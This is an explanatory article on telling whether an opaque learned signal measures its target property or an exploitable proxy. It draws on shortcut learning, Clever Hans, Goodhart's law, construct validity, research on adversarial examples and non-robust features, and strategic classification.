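# How to Tell Whether an Opaque Learned Signal Measures a Property or an Exploitable Proxy

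## What is the difference between measuring a property and measuring a proxy?

In machine learning, an opaque signal is a feature or score that a model has learned and whose basis people cannot readily interpret. Banks block payments based on such signals, and phones unlock based on them. The target property is the fact the designers care about, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or whether a live person is in front of the camera. The signal may measure that property, or it may measure a proxy, which is correlated with the property but can vary independently of it. The two cases look alike as long as the correlation holds. The difference appears when somebody learns to imitate the proxy, or when circumstances change and the correlation breaks down. The system is usually in use by then, so the practical problem is to tell the cases apart beforehand, without being able to interpret the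 signal.

### From labelled examples to a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, using a rule learned from examples rather than written by hand. Its developers collect the examples, label each with the right answer (such as "genuine" or "fake"), and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels as closely as it can. A feature is any quantity in the input, or computed from it, that can affect the output. It may be the amount of a payment or a combination of thousands of pixel values that nobody has a name for.

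The model gives each new input a score, which is higher the more the input resembles the genuine class. The system accepts inputs that score above a threshold and rejects the rest. Accepting a fake is a false acceptance, and rejecting a genuine input is a false rejection. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so the error rate at one arbitrary threshold is a poor measure of the model as a whole. Researchers therefore report summary measures such as the equal error rate (EER) and the area under the curve (AUC). The EER is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, and guessing gives 50%. The AUC is the area under a plot of the share of genuine samples accepted against the share of fakes accepted as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen genuine sample scores higher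 than a randomly chosen fake, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5.

As Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, anyone who has the scores and the true labels can compute all of these figures. The calculation uses no other information, such as why a sample scored high.

### Why a test on data from the same source cannot separate them

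The standard check on a classifier is to set aside part of the data at random before training and count the errors on that part. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what else it establishes. For a model f and n held-out examples, each an input x with a label y, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

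where ℓ is the penalty for answering f(x) when the truth is y. This average estimates the expected error, the one the model would show over endless further examples from the same distribution. The estimate is sound if the test data are independent of the model, if the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and if there are enough of them. That is a strong guarantee, but it stops at the edge of that distribution. Any claim about other data, or about the ability named in the task's title, needs further assumptions and separate evidence for them.

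A model's score on a test can overstate how well it will do even on new data collected in much the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by imitating the original procedure, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking held.

A model can score well on a test without having learned the property the test is meant to measure. In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the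 shapes, because it had learned position. At least three features separated stars from moons in the original pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Held-out pictures from the same source cannot show which feature the network uses, however many there are.

Position in this experiment was a shortcut, a proxy that a model relies on because it happened to predict the label in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues describe less artificial cases. One model recognised cows well on grass but not in other settings. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and then predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

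### A worked example

Suppose a test has 2,000 voice recordings, 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake. Most of the genuine speakers sat in a room with a faint hum, which is present in 950 of the genuine recordings and 50 of the fakes. The hum has nothing to do with whether a voice is real. A "cue detector" accepts any recording that contains the hum, while a "property detector" responds to whether the voice is real. Both are wrong on 5% of the recordings in each class. If forgers then learn about the hum and add it to every fake, the cue detector will accept all 1,000 fakes.

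| | Cue detector | Property detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original test: genuine accepted | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Original test: fakes rejected | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Original test: accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Forgers copy the hum: genuine accepted | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Forgers copy the hum: fakes rejected | 0 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Forgers copy the hum: accuracy | 47.5% | 95% |

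The other measures don't distinguish the two detectors on the original test either. Both have false-acceptance and false-rejection rates of 5%, and if they give only yes-or-no answers, both have an AUC of 0.95.

The 47.5% accuracy understates the cue detector's failure, because the detector now catches no fakes. Accuracy depends on how common fakes are. If only 20 of the 2,000 recordings were fake, the same failure would lower accuracy from 95% to about 94%, and someone watching a dashboard might well miss it.

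The original test contains some evidence of the difference, because the hum and the label disagree in 100 recordings. The cue detector gets all 100 wrong, while the property detector gets about 95 right if its mistakes are unrelated to the hum. But someone has to suspect the hum before they can sort the recordings by it, and an opaque signal doesn't come with a list of cues to check. If the hum had always agreed with the label, there would also be no disagreements to examine.

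Sahidullah and colleagues produced something close to this on real data. They took a public collection of genuine and machine-made speech and added white noise to only one class, in both the training and the test recordings. They then trained two spoofing detectors, models that judge whether a biometric sample is genuine or faked, using an older statistical design for one and a modern neural network for the other. Equal error rates were between 0% and 0.22%. When the noise was added to one class in training and the opposite class in the test, the rates were above 99.8%. A detector that had learned nothing would score 50%, so a rate near 100% means that the detectors sorted the recordings almost perfectly by noise and got nearly every label backwards. Not every irrelevant difference had this effect. With loudness normalisation instead of noise, the statistical detector's error stayed between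 7.6% and 9.0% in all four arrangements.

### Clever Hans

The best-known example of a shortcut involves a horse named Hans, which a mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and also seemed to read and to know the calendar. A commission investigated in 1904 and correctly concluded that von Osten was not cheating.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested whether the horse Hans relied on cues from his questioners. He showed Hans numbered cards. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present knew it, he was right in 8% of 49. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The questioners were cueing him unintentionally. They bent slightly forward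 after posing the problem, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, their heads jerked slightly upward, and he stopped.

Until then, the questioner had usually known the answer, so the public would have learned nothing new from a thousand more demonstrations like that. An intervention settled the matter. This is a deliberate change to one aspect of the situation, made to see whether the response follows it. An intervention can mislead if it only partly removes a cue. Von Osten's first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen past them. Hans got 72% of those doubtful cases right. Von Osten counted them as cases where the horse saw nothing, which brings the "unseen" score to roughly half correct and wrongly suggests that Hans did not need to see anyone.

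The name stuck. Machine-learning researchers now speak of the Clever Hans effect when a model gets the right answers from the wrong cue.

### Imitation, change and Goodhart's law

Forgers who copy the hum are gaming the detector, because they change a feature to get a better decision without changing the target property. The hum can also fail as a cue without any forger. Suppose the recording room gets a new ventilation system and the hum disappears from every recording, genuine or fake. The cue detector now rejects everything. Its accuracy is 50%, close to the 47.5% it had under attack, but its errors are now rejected customers instead of accepted fakes.

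These failures call for different kinds of evidence. An imitator looks for the weakest point and goes straight to it, so performance on average samples is a poor guide to what will happen. Change over time is not aimed at the detector. It may be slow, it may do little harm, and past data may give some idea of its pace. (Statisticians divide it further, into covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, and concept drift, where the same input comes to imply a different chance of the label.)

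Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. According to a web note by McIntyre (2000), this happened in monetary policy because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, later gave the law its familiar general form, which is that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target.

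Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the mildest with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Height correlates only imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will, on average, be less able than their height suggests. Pushing a proxy to extremes can also take it outside the range where the correlation held. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two mechanisms. Acting on a proxy that does not cause the goal may not change the goal, and adversaries may deliberately game the proxy. Only this last mechanism requires an adversary. The new ventilation system is not an example of Goodhart's law, because nobody was optimising the hum.

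How much a proxy misleads under selection pressure depends on how its discrepancy from the goal is distributed, which an average correlation does not reveal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If ξ follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If the extreme values of ξ follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A proxy can therefore correlate well with the goal across a whole test set and still mislead among the high scores that an attacker selects for.

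### Construct validity

Psychologists have worried about this problem for longer than computer scientists, because they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl named the problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A test has construct validity if it measures the unobservable thing (the construct) it is meant to measure.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the idea to computational systems. They stress that validity is always a matter of degree, and two of the checks they describe bear directly on proxies. A measure should agree with other validated measures of the same construct, and it should not track things unrelated to the construct. They warn that scores predicting reoffending from arrest records will tend to agree with other scores that also treat arrests as crimes, so this agreement does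 not show that the scores measure crime. The cue detector would likewise agree with any other detector that had learned the hum from the same recordings.

*The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. The cue detector doesn't meet this definition, because its output stays the same when a fake voice replaces a real one and the hum remains. But the definition leaves a gap that matters for security. If a forging tool leaves a faint artefact in every fake, a detector that picks up the artefact counts as valid, because the fakery causes the score. That detector will stop working when forgers get a tool that doesn't leave the artefact.

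Freiesleben and Zezulka use the causal view to define validity and a second tradition to explain how to establish it. In that second tradition, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score. "This detector will make about 5% errors on further recordings from this collection" may be well supported while "this detector recognises live speakers" is not, even though both rest on the same number. Researchers don't always say which conclusion they mean. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, mostly from leading academic conferences, and found that only about half of the articles discussed their benchmark's validity.

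### Opaque signals and proxies

Whether people can interpret a signal is independent of whether it is a proxy. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for their care needs. Anyone can understand a cost in dollars, but it is still a proxy because it also depends on access to care, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

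An opaque signal can also work for the right reasons. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes networks that may succeed by using features that generalise well but that people have no concept for. His examples include AlphaFold2, Google's system for predicting protein shapes. In a 2020 competition, its predictions matched the measured structures to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases, but it is very hard to work out which concepts such a network has learned.

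A readable signal at least gives critics a starting point. Anyone who knows that a score stands for cost can check what else affects cost, which is how the problem with the care models was discovered.

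## Can a signal that people cannot interpret still be real?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. For example, an altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but the classifier labels it a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the alteration often changes a pattern that people cannot see but that does predict the label, in new pictures as well as old ones. Many researchers had instead regarded these errors as a malfunction that better models would not have. On the paper's account, a signal can look like noise and still carry information about the world, though not necessarily about the target property.

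### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

E stands for the average over the distribution that the data come from. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so the condition requires a correlation of at least ρ between them. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

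E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Here δ is a change to the input, and "inf" means that each input gets the permitted change that hurts most. The permitted changes might be those that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its correlation becomes negative under the worst permitted changes.

The two formulas relate to human perception only through the choice of permitted changes. If people cannot see those changes, a feature that the changes can reverse must depend on something people cannot see.

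A feature can be very accurate and very fragile, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two classes of picture differ in one bright spot and, much more faintly, in 10,000 other pixels. In units of ordinary random variation, the spot averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, while each of the other pixels averages +0.03 or −0.03. Nobody could see that difference in a single pixel, but averaging 10,000 independent pixels shrinks the random variation by a factor of 100, to 0.01, which leaves the two classes far apart. An attacker who can shift every pixel by up to 0.06 can move that average from +0.03 to −0.03, the value for the other class, while barely changing the spot.

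| | Average of 10,000 faint differences | One bright spot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary pictures | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Correlation with the label | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Correct after the worst permitted change | 0.1% | 97.4% |
| Correlation after the worst permitted change | −0.95 | 0.87 |

For features like these, which are weighted sums of pixels, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula for the correlation under attack:

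E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖<sub>Σ</sub>.

The weights are a, and ε is the size of the permitted change. The numerator ‖a‖\* is the most that a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and the denominator ‖a‖<sub>Σ</sub> is the sum's ordinary spread. A feature is therefore fragile if an attacker can move it far relative to how much it normally varies. For the faint average, the penalty is 0.06/0.0316, or about 1.90, which lowers the correlation from 0.95 to −0.95.

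Ordinary training takes no account of this. In the simplest model that Ilyas and colleagues discuss, a classifier adds up its features with weights w and answers with the sign of the total. Training minimises

−E[y · (b + Σ w<sub>f</sub> f(x))],

where b is a constant. Each feature enters this expression only through its correlation with the label on unaltered data. In the example, the faint average has the higher correlation, so training favours it over the spot. A dog's ears have no special status for the classifier if some invisible pattern predicts "dog" equally well. Adversarial training changes the objective. It minimises the loss after the worst permitted change to each input, which penalises reliance on features that such changes can reverse.

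The definition of a "useful, non-robust feature" covers more than it appears to. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets it, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features that meet it. The case for invisible but informative patterns therefore rests mainly on an experiment.

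### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary trained network to relabel its own training pictures. They altered each picture very slightly so that the network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that looks like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the resulting collection would look mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered test pictures with their true labels.

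They chose the new labels in two ways. Under random relabelling, each picture gets a random class. Under fixed relabelling, the new class depends on the old one, so that, for example, every picture of a dog is labelled as a cat. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes of animal.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
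|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned to connect those quirks with the labels. That wouldn't have helped it classify real test pictures, so it would have scored no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

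Fixed relabelling is the harder test because everything a person can see in its training pictures predicts the wrong class. A network that had learned to answer "cat" when a picture looks like a dog would get almost every real dog wrong. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the network must often have followed the invisible patterns when the visible ones predicted a different class.

The experiment also offers evidence about why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that scored higher on the original test pictures were also fooled more often by the first network's adversarial examples. We would expect this if different networks pick up the same fragile patterns from the same data.

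But the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so a shortcut can also count as "useful". *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the research team's reply to its critics, gives an example. Suppose a moderately accurate model associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels pictures accordingly. A new model trained on those labels will learn the same association and beat chance on the test set. The background is then a useful feature by the definition, even though it is a proxy for the animal. The experiment shows that a pattern nobody can interpret is not necessarily noise, but it cannot show that such a pattern measures the target property.

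### Leakage and replication

Random relabelling has a weakness. Altering a dog picture until a network classifies it as a cat may also make its visible features slightly more cat-like. Those features are otherwise unrelated to the randomly assigned labels, so the new network could learn something from even a slight change.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much robust features leak by training a simple classifier on the relabelled pictures, using only ten features he could prove were robust. After random relabelling, it got 23.5% of the real CIFAR-10 test pictures right, well above the 10% expected from guessing. This is a lower bound, because more complex robust features might leak more. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the original result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share than his comparison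 suggests. After fixed relabelling, the same classifier got only 6.81% right, which is below the guessing rate and so no sign of leakage. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed fixed relabelling partly to deal with leakage.

Repeat experiments have reproduced the direction of the fixed-relabelling result but not its size. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, 2021) and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran repeated the fixed version with two kinds of limit on the alterations.

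| | Random relabelling | Fixed relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Springer and colleagues | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Nakkiran, limit on the overall change | – | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran, limit on each pixel | – | 23.7% |

Differences in the networks the groups used and the changes they permitted may explain the spread. Every figure is above 10%. But in Nakkiran's run with a limit on the change to each pixel, the network gave the true class for 23.7% of the original test pictures and the shifted, wrong class for 40.4%, so visible features had the stronger influence in that run. With a limit on the overall change instead, the network gave the true class for 33.2% and the shifted class for 27.3%.

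### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples fit the older "malfunction" view. He constructed alterations that fool one network but rarely fool another trained for the same task. They fooled a freshly trained network in 0.8% or 1.7% of cases, depending on the kind of limit placed on the alteration, compared with 52.1% and 82.5% for ordinary attacks. When he repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment with these alterations, the new network got only 2.5% to 2.8% of the original test pictures right, because it had learned the visible features with their wrong labels, as a person would have.

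A second demonstration used data with no invisible pattern. Each picture was all black or all white, with a little random variation in each pixel, and about 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can separate the two classes even after very large changes to the pictures. Nakkiran trained a network until it fit nearly all of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust if he stopped training after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from overfitting.

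Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that many adversarial examples exploit useful features, and that repairing malfunctions will therefore not remove the vulnerability.

Crawford and colleagues looked for a way to tell which explanation applies to a given adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an alteration that fooled the original also affected the copies. With changes of up to 3 steps per pixel on the usual 255-step brightness scale, 39.6% of the successful alterations barely affected the copies. At 8 steps, this fell to 0.2%. Attacks that could use larger changes almost always affected a feature that all the networks had learned.

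Pictures altered by an ordinary attack kept their false label about 95% of the time after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. When the alterations were designed to fool only one network, about 86% of the pictures went back to their original label after the same changes.

The test with retrained copies assumes that if an alteration affects many networks, it has changed a pattern in the data. Recent work on superposition complicates this. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and with too many features the directions cannot all be at right angles. If feature i has strength a<sub>i</sub> and direction v<sub>i</sub>, then reading off feature j gives

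a<sub>j</sub> + Σ a<sub>i</sub>(v<sub>j</sub> · v<sub>i</sub>), summed over all i other than j.

The second term is interference, which usually stays small because few features are active at once. An attacker can make the interference add up by slightly activating many unrelated features in a combination that natural pictures never produce.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. They think the alterations in the relabelling experiment contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, and that the new network learns from those. In small artificial networks, they found that vulnerability rose with superposition and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial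 training, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that it complements explanations based on the data. In their artificial task, the success rate of attacks carried from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements of features became more alike. Correlations in the training data shape those arrangements. An attack can therefore work on many separately trained networks because they share the same interference, even if the data contains no fragile pattern that predicts the label.

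The two accounts may describe parts of one process. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers had chosen which features were robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust features. With fewer features to represent, the network needed less superposition. Dropping non-robust features could therefore explain the fall in superposition that Gorton and Lewis observed.

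### Fragments of visible things

Even a pattern that comes from the data may be more familiar than it looks. Springer and colleagues distinguish artefacts unrelated to the visible object from small fragments of it, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A network might respond to a fragment that a small change can erase or imitate. The change alone would look like noise to a person, even though the feature is part of an ordinary object.

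Researchers tested whether non-robust features are all separate artefacts. They used networks that should have learned mainly non-robust features, because the networks were trained on relabelled pictures. They tested these networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If non-robust features were all separate artefacts, the rebuilt pictures would not contain them, and the networks would do no better than guessing.

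After random relabelling, the networks classified 21% to 23% of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but leakage could explain some of that. After fixed relabelling they got 11% to 14% right, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The result was clearer on the nine animal classes from ImageNet, where they got 22% to 24% right and guessing would get 11%. Springer and colleagues point out that the visible features push a network trained by fixed relabelling towards wrong answers, so even a small margin above chance is informative.

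The rebuilt pictures may not be as clean as this argument requires. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on such pictures went back to using non-robust features. The researchers take this as support for the idea that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones. It could also mean that the rebuilding process leaves separate artefacts in the pictures.

### Usefulness across learning methods

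Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue for a stricter standard in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, which is that a truly useful feature should also help ways of learning that don't use labels. They reason that a network trained with labels will use even a meaningless mark if somebody plants it in the pictures of one class, so helping such a network is weak evidence that a feature is real.

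They compared ordinary training with three methods that use no labels at first. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar internal descriptions to two altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion models learn to remove added noise. After each kind of training, the researchers kept the learned descriptions and trained a linear classifier on them with labels.

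Call the resulting accuracy U(g, T), where g is the kind of feature in the training pictures and T is the learning method. Let U(T) be the accuracy when the same method learns from ordinary pictures. The score for a kind of feature is its worst ratio over all the methods:

min<sub>T</sub> U(g, T) / U(T).

Dividing by U(T) prevents a method that does badly on all images from dominating the comparison. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Ilyas and colleagues had reported nearly equal figures for the two under ordinary training alone, 0.854 and 0.823.

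A score of 0.307 is low, but for a method that reaches 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures, it corresponds to about 25%, compared with 10% for guessing. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels, and these too were specific to the learning method used. Features taken from contrastive learning gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but 18.7% under ordinary training. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method.

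Their criterion measures how widely learning methods can use a feature, not whether the feature carries information. A method that fills in hidden parts of a picture is unlikely to represent a faint pattern that barely affects the picture's appearance, even if the pattern predicts the label almost perfectly. The average of 10,000 faint differences in the earlier example might well fail the criterion for this reason. The score also depends on which methods the researchers include, because adding another method can lower the minimum but never raise it.

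Passing would not show that the signal measures the property either. A prominent shortcut, such as the metal token on the X-rays or the noise added to the voice recordings, could also score well because several learning methods could easily represent it.

Li and colleagues also concluded that robust features in the data are not enough to make a model robust, though this is now disputed. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues used stronger attacks to test networks trained on such pictures. They found little robustness in those trained the ordinary way and almost none in those trained by contrastive learning.

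Crawford and colleagues confirmed the gap. Against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, an adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate, while a network trained normally on the rebuilt pictures was 2.0% accurate. But most of the successful attacks on the normally trained network exploited non-robust features, which it had relearned from the supposedly robust pictures. They think the gap shows how hard it is to put only robust features into a dataset, and is little evidence of what a model could do with robust features alone.

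### What fragile features do to accuracy

Non-robust features can mislead a model even when nobody has altered the input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network correctly classified 5,002 photographs that the adversarially trained network got wrong, and the reverse happened on 2,140. The ordinary network was more accurate overall, at about 76% to 70%, but its extra non-robust features seem to have made it misclassify some photographs that it could otherwise have classified correctly.

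Filtering out fine detail lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on the 5,002 pictures from 100% to 23.7%, while a milder filter raised its accuracy on the 2,140 from 0% to 31.8%. The starting figures exaggerate the contrast because Zhang and colleagues selected the groups by whether the ordinary network was right, so its accuracy could not rise in the first group or fall in the second.

The balance can reverse with different images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied five collections of medical images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They first repeated the random-relabelling experiment. The resulting networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Because the labels were random, leakage of robust features may have contributed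 to both figures.

They then compared networks free to use any feature with adversarially trained networks, which rely mostly on robust features. They tested both kinds of network on the original images and on versions degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar effects. Each figure is the average of the accuracies for the individual classes.

| | Any feature | Mostly robust features |
|---|---|---|
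| Tissue slides, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Eye scans, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Eye scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

In these two collections, the opaque features added 10 to 12 percentage points on clean images from the same source, but the networks that used them did far worse on degraded images. Mouton and colleagues did not test images from new hospitals. They also did not train the networks to cope with degradation, which might have narrowed the gap.

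The pneumonia X-rays were an exception, because a network trained only on their non-robust features still did well on degraded images. Under attack, its accuracy fell to nearly zero, as did that of every network without adversarial training. A signal can therefore withstand ordinary changes in image quality and still be easy for an attacker to reverse.

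## Which signals can be imitated without changing the property?

The attacks on image classifiers had a fixed limit on how much each pixel could change, and the attacker could make any change within that limit without penalty. People who apply for a loan or a university place, by contrast, can change almost anything about their records or behaviour, but every change takes money or effort. Some changes also alter the property the decision-maker cares about, as when a student prepares for an exam by studying rather than by buying the answers.

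### When a change is worth its cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the problem as a game. A decision-maker publishes a classifier f, which answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features x knows f and can change x to some other set of features x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The person chooses the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

On the scale used here, going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected person changes their features only if some acceptable x′ costs less than 2. In general, people change their features when the gain from a better decision exceeds the cost of the cheapest change that secures it.

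The decision-maker's payoff is the share of correct decisions,

Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))],

where h gives the true answer and Δ(x) stands for the features that the person ends up with. The true answer depends on the original x, so the model assumes that changing features never changes the truth. In the example that Hardt and colleagues give, the number of books in a family's home correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads, and their children would be no better at school.

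One defence is to raise the pass mark. Suppose a lender uses a score that applicants can raise at a cost of 1 per point. Those who naturally score 10 or more are good borrowers, and a loan is worth 10 to everyone. If the pass mark is 10, anyone who starts at 1 or above will buy the missing points. If it is 19, only those who start at 10 or above will find it worthwhile to reach it, so the lender again accepts the good borrowers and rejects the rest. But a good borrower who starts at 10 now has to spend 9 on a change that benefits nobody.

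This defence also works only if every applicant pays the same price per point. An applicant who pays 0.5 per point can climb from 0 to 19 for 9.5 and get the loan. An applicant who starts at 14 but pays 2 per point will give up, because the 5 missing points would cost 10, which is as much as the loan is worth.

How well a decision-maker can do in general depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy when costs are separable, which means that they have the form

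c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

Books fit this form because going from 50 books to 100 costs as much as buying 50 books. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, and even when the assumed costs were quite inaccurate.

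Most research on incentive-aware machine learning assumes that the decision-maker knows how much money or effort a change takes and that people know the decision rule, according to Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025). Podimata considers the second assumption far from reality.

### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, dropped the assumption that the truth stays fixed. They treat a person's response as an intervention and ask what it does to the true label Y. Gaming leaves Y unchanged, while improvement raises it along with the model's output. For a whole population, they define the improvement that a rule f brings about as

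I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get hired will improve. But the extra contributions won't make them more skilled if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. Records of past applicants may look the same in both cases.

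This is why Miller and colleagues conclude that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as discovering cause and effect. They prove this by reduction, showing that a method for solving the first problem would also solve the second. Such a method would always find a rule that encourages improvement or report that none exists. In a version of the hiring problem where applicants can change only their open-source contributions, it would find a rule exactly when contributions cause skill, so its answer would show whether they do. The method therefore needs causal knowledge, which a good fit to past data does not supply.

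An invented loan example shows how the choice of rule affects what people do. A lender gives points for keeping a phone well charged, which we assume is associated with reliable repayment but doesn't cause it, and for paying off old debts, which does make a borrower better able to repay. An applicant who is two points short can gain each point with 1 unit of effort through the phone or 4 units through the debts.

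| What the rule uses | Value of approval | Cheapest way to pass | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and debts | 10 | Charge the phone, for 2 | Games, and is 8 better off |
| Debts only | 10 | Pay off debts, for 8 | Improves, and is 2 better off |
| Phone and debts | 5 | Charge the phone, for 2 | Games, and is 3 better off |
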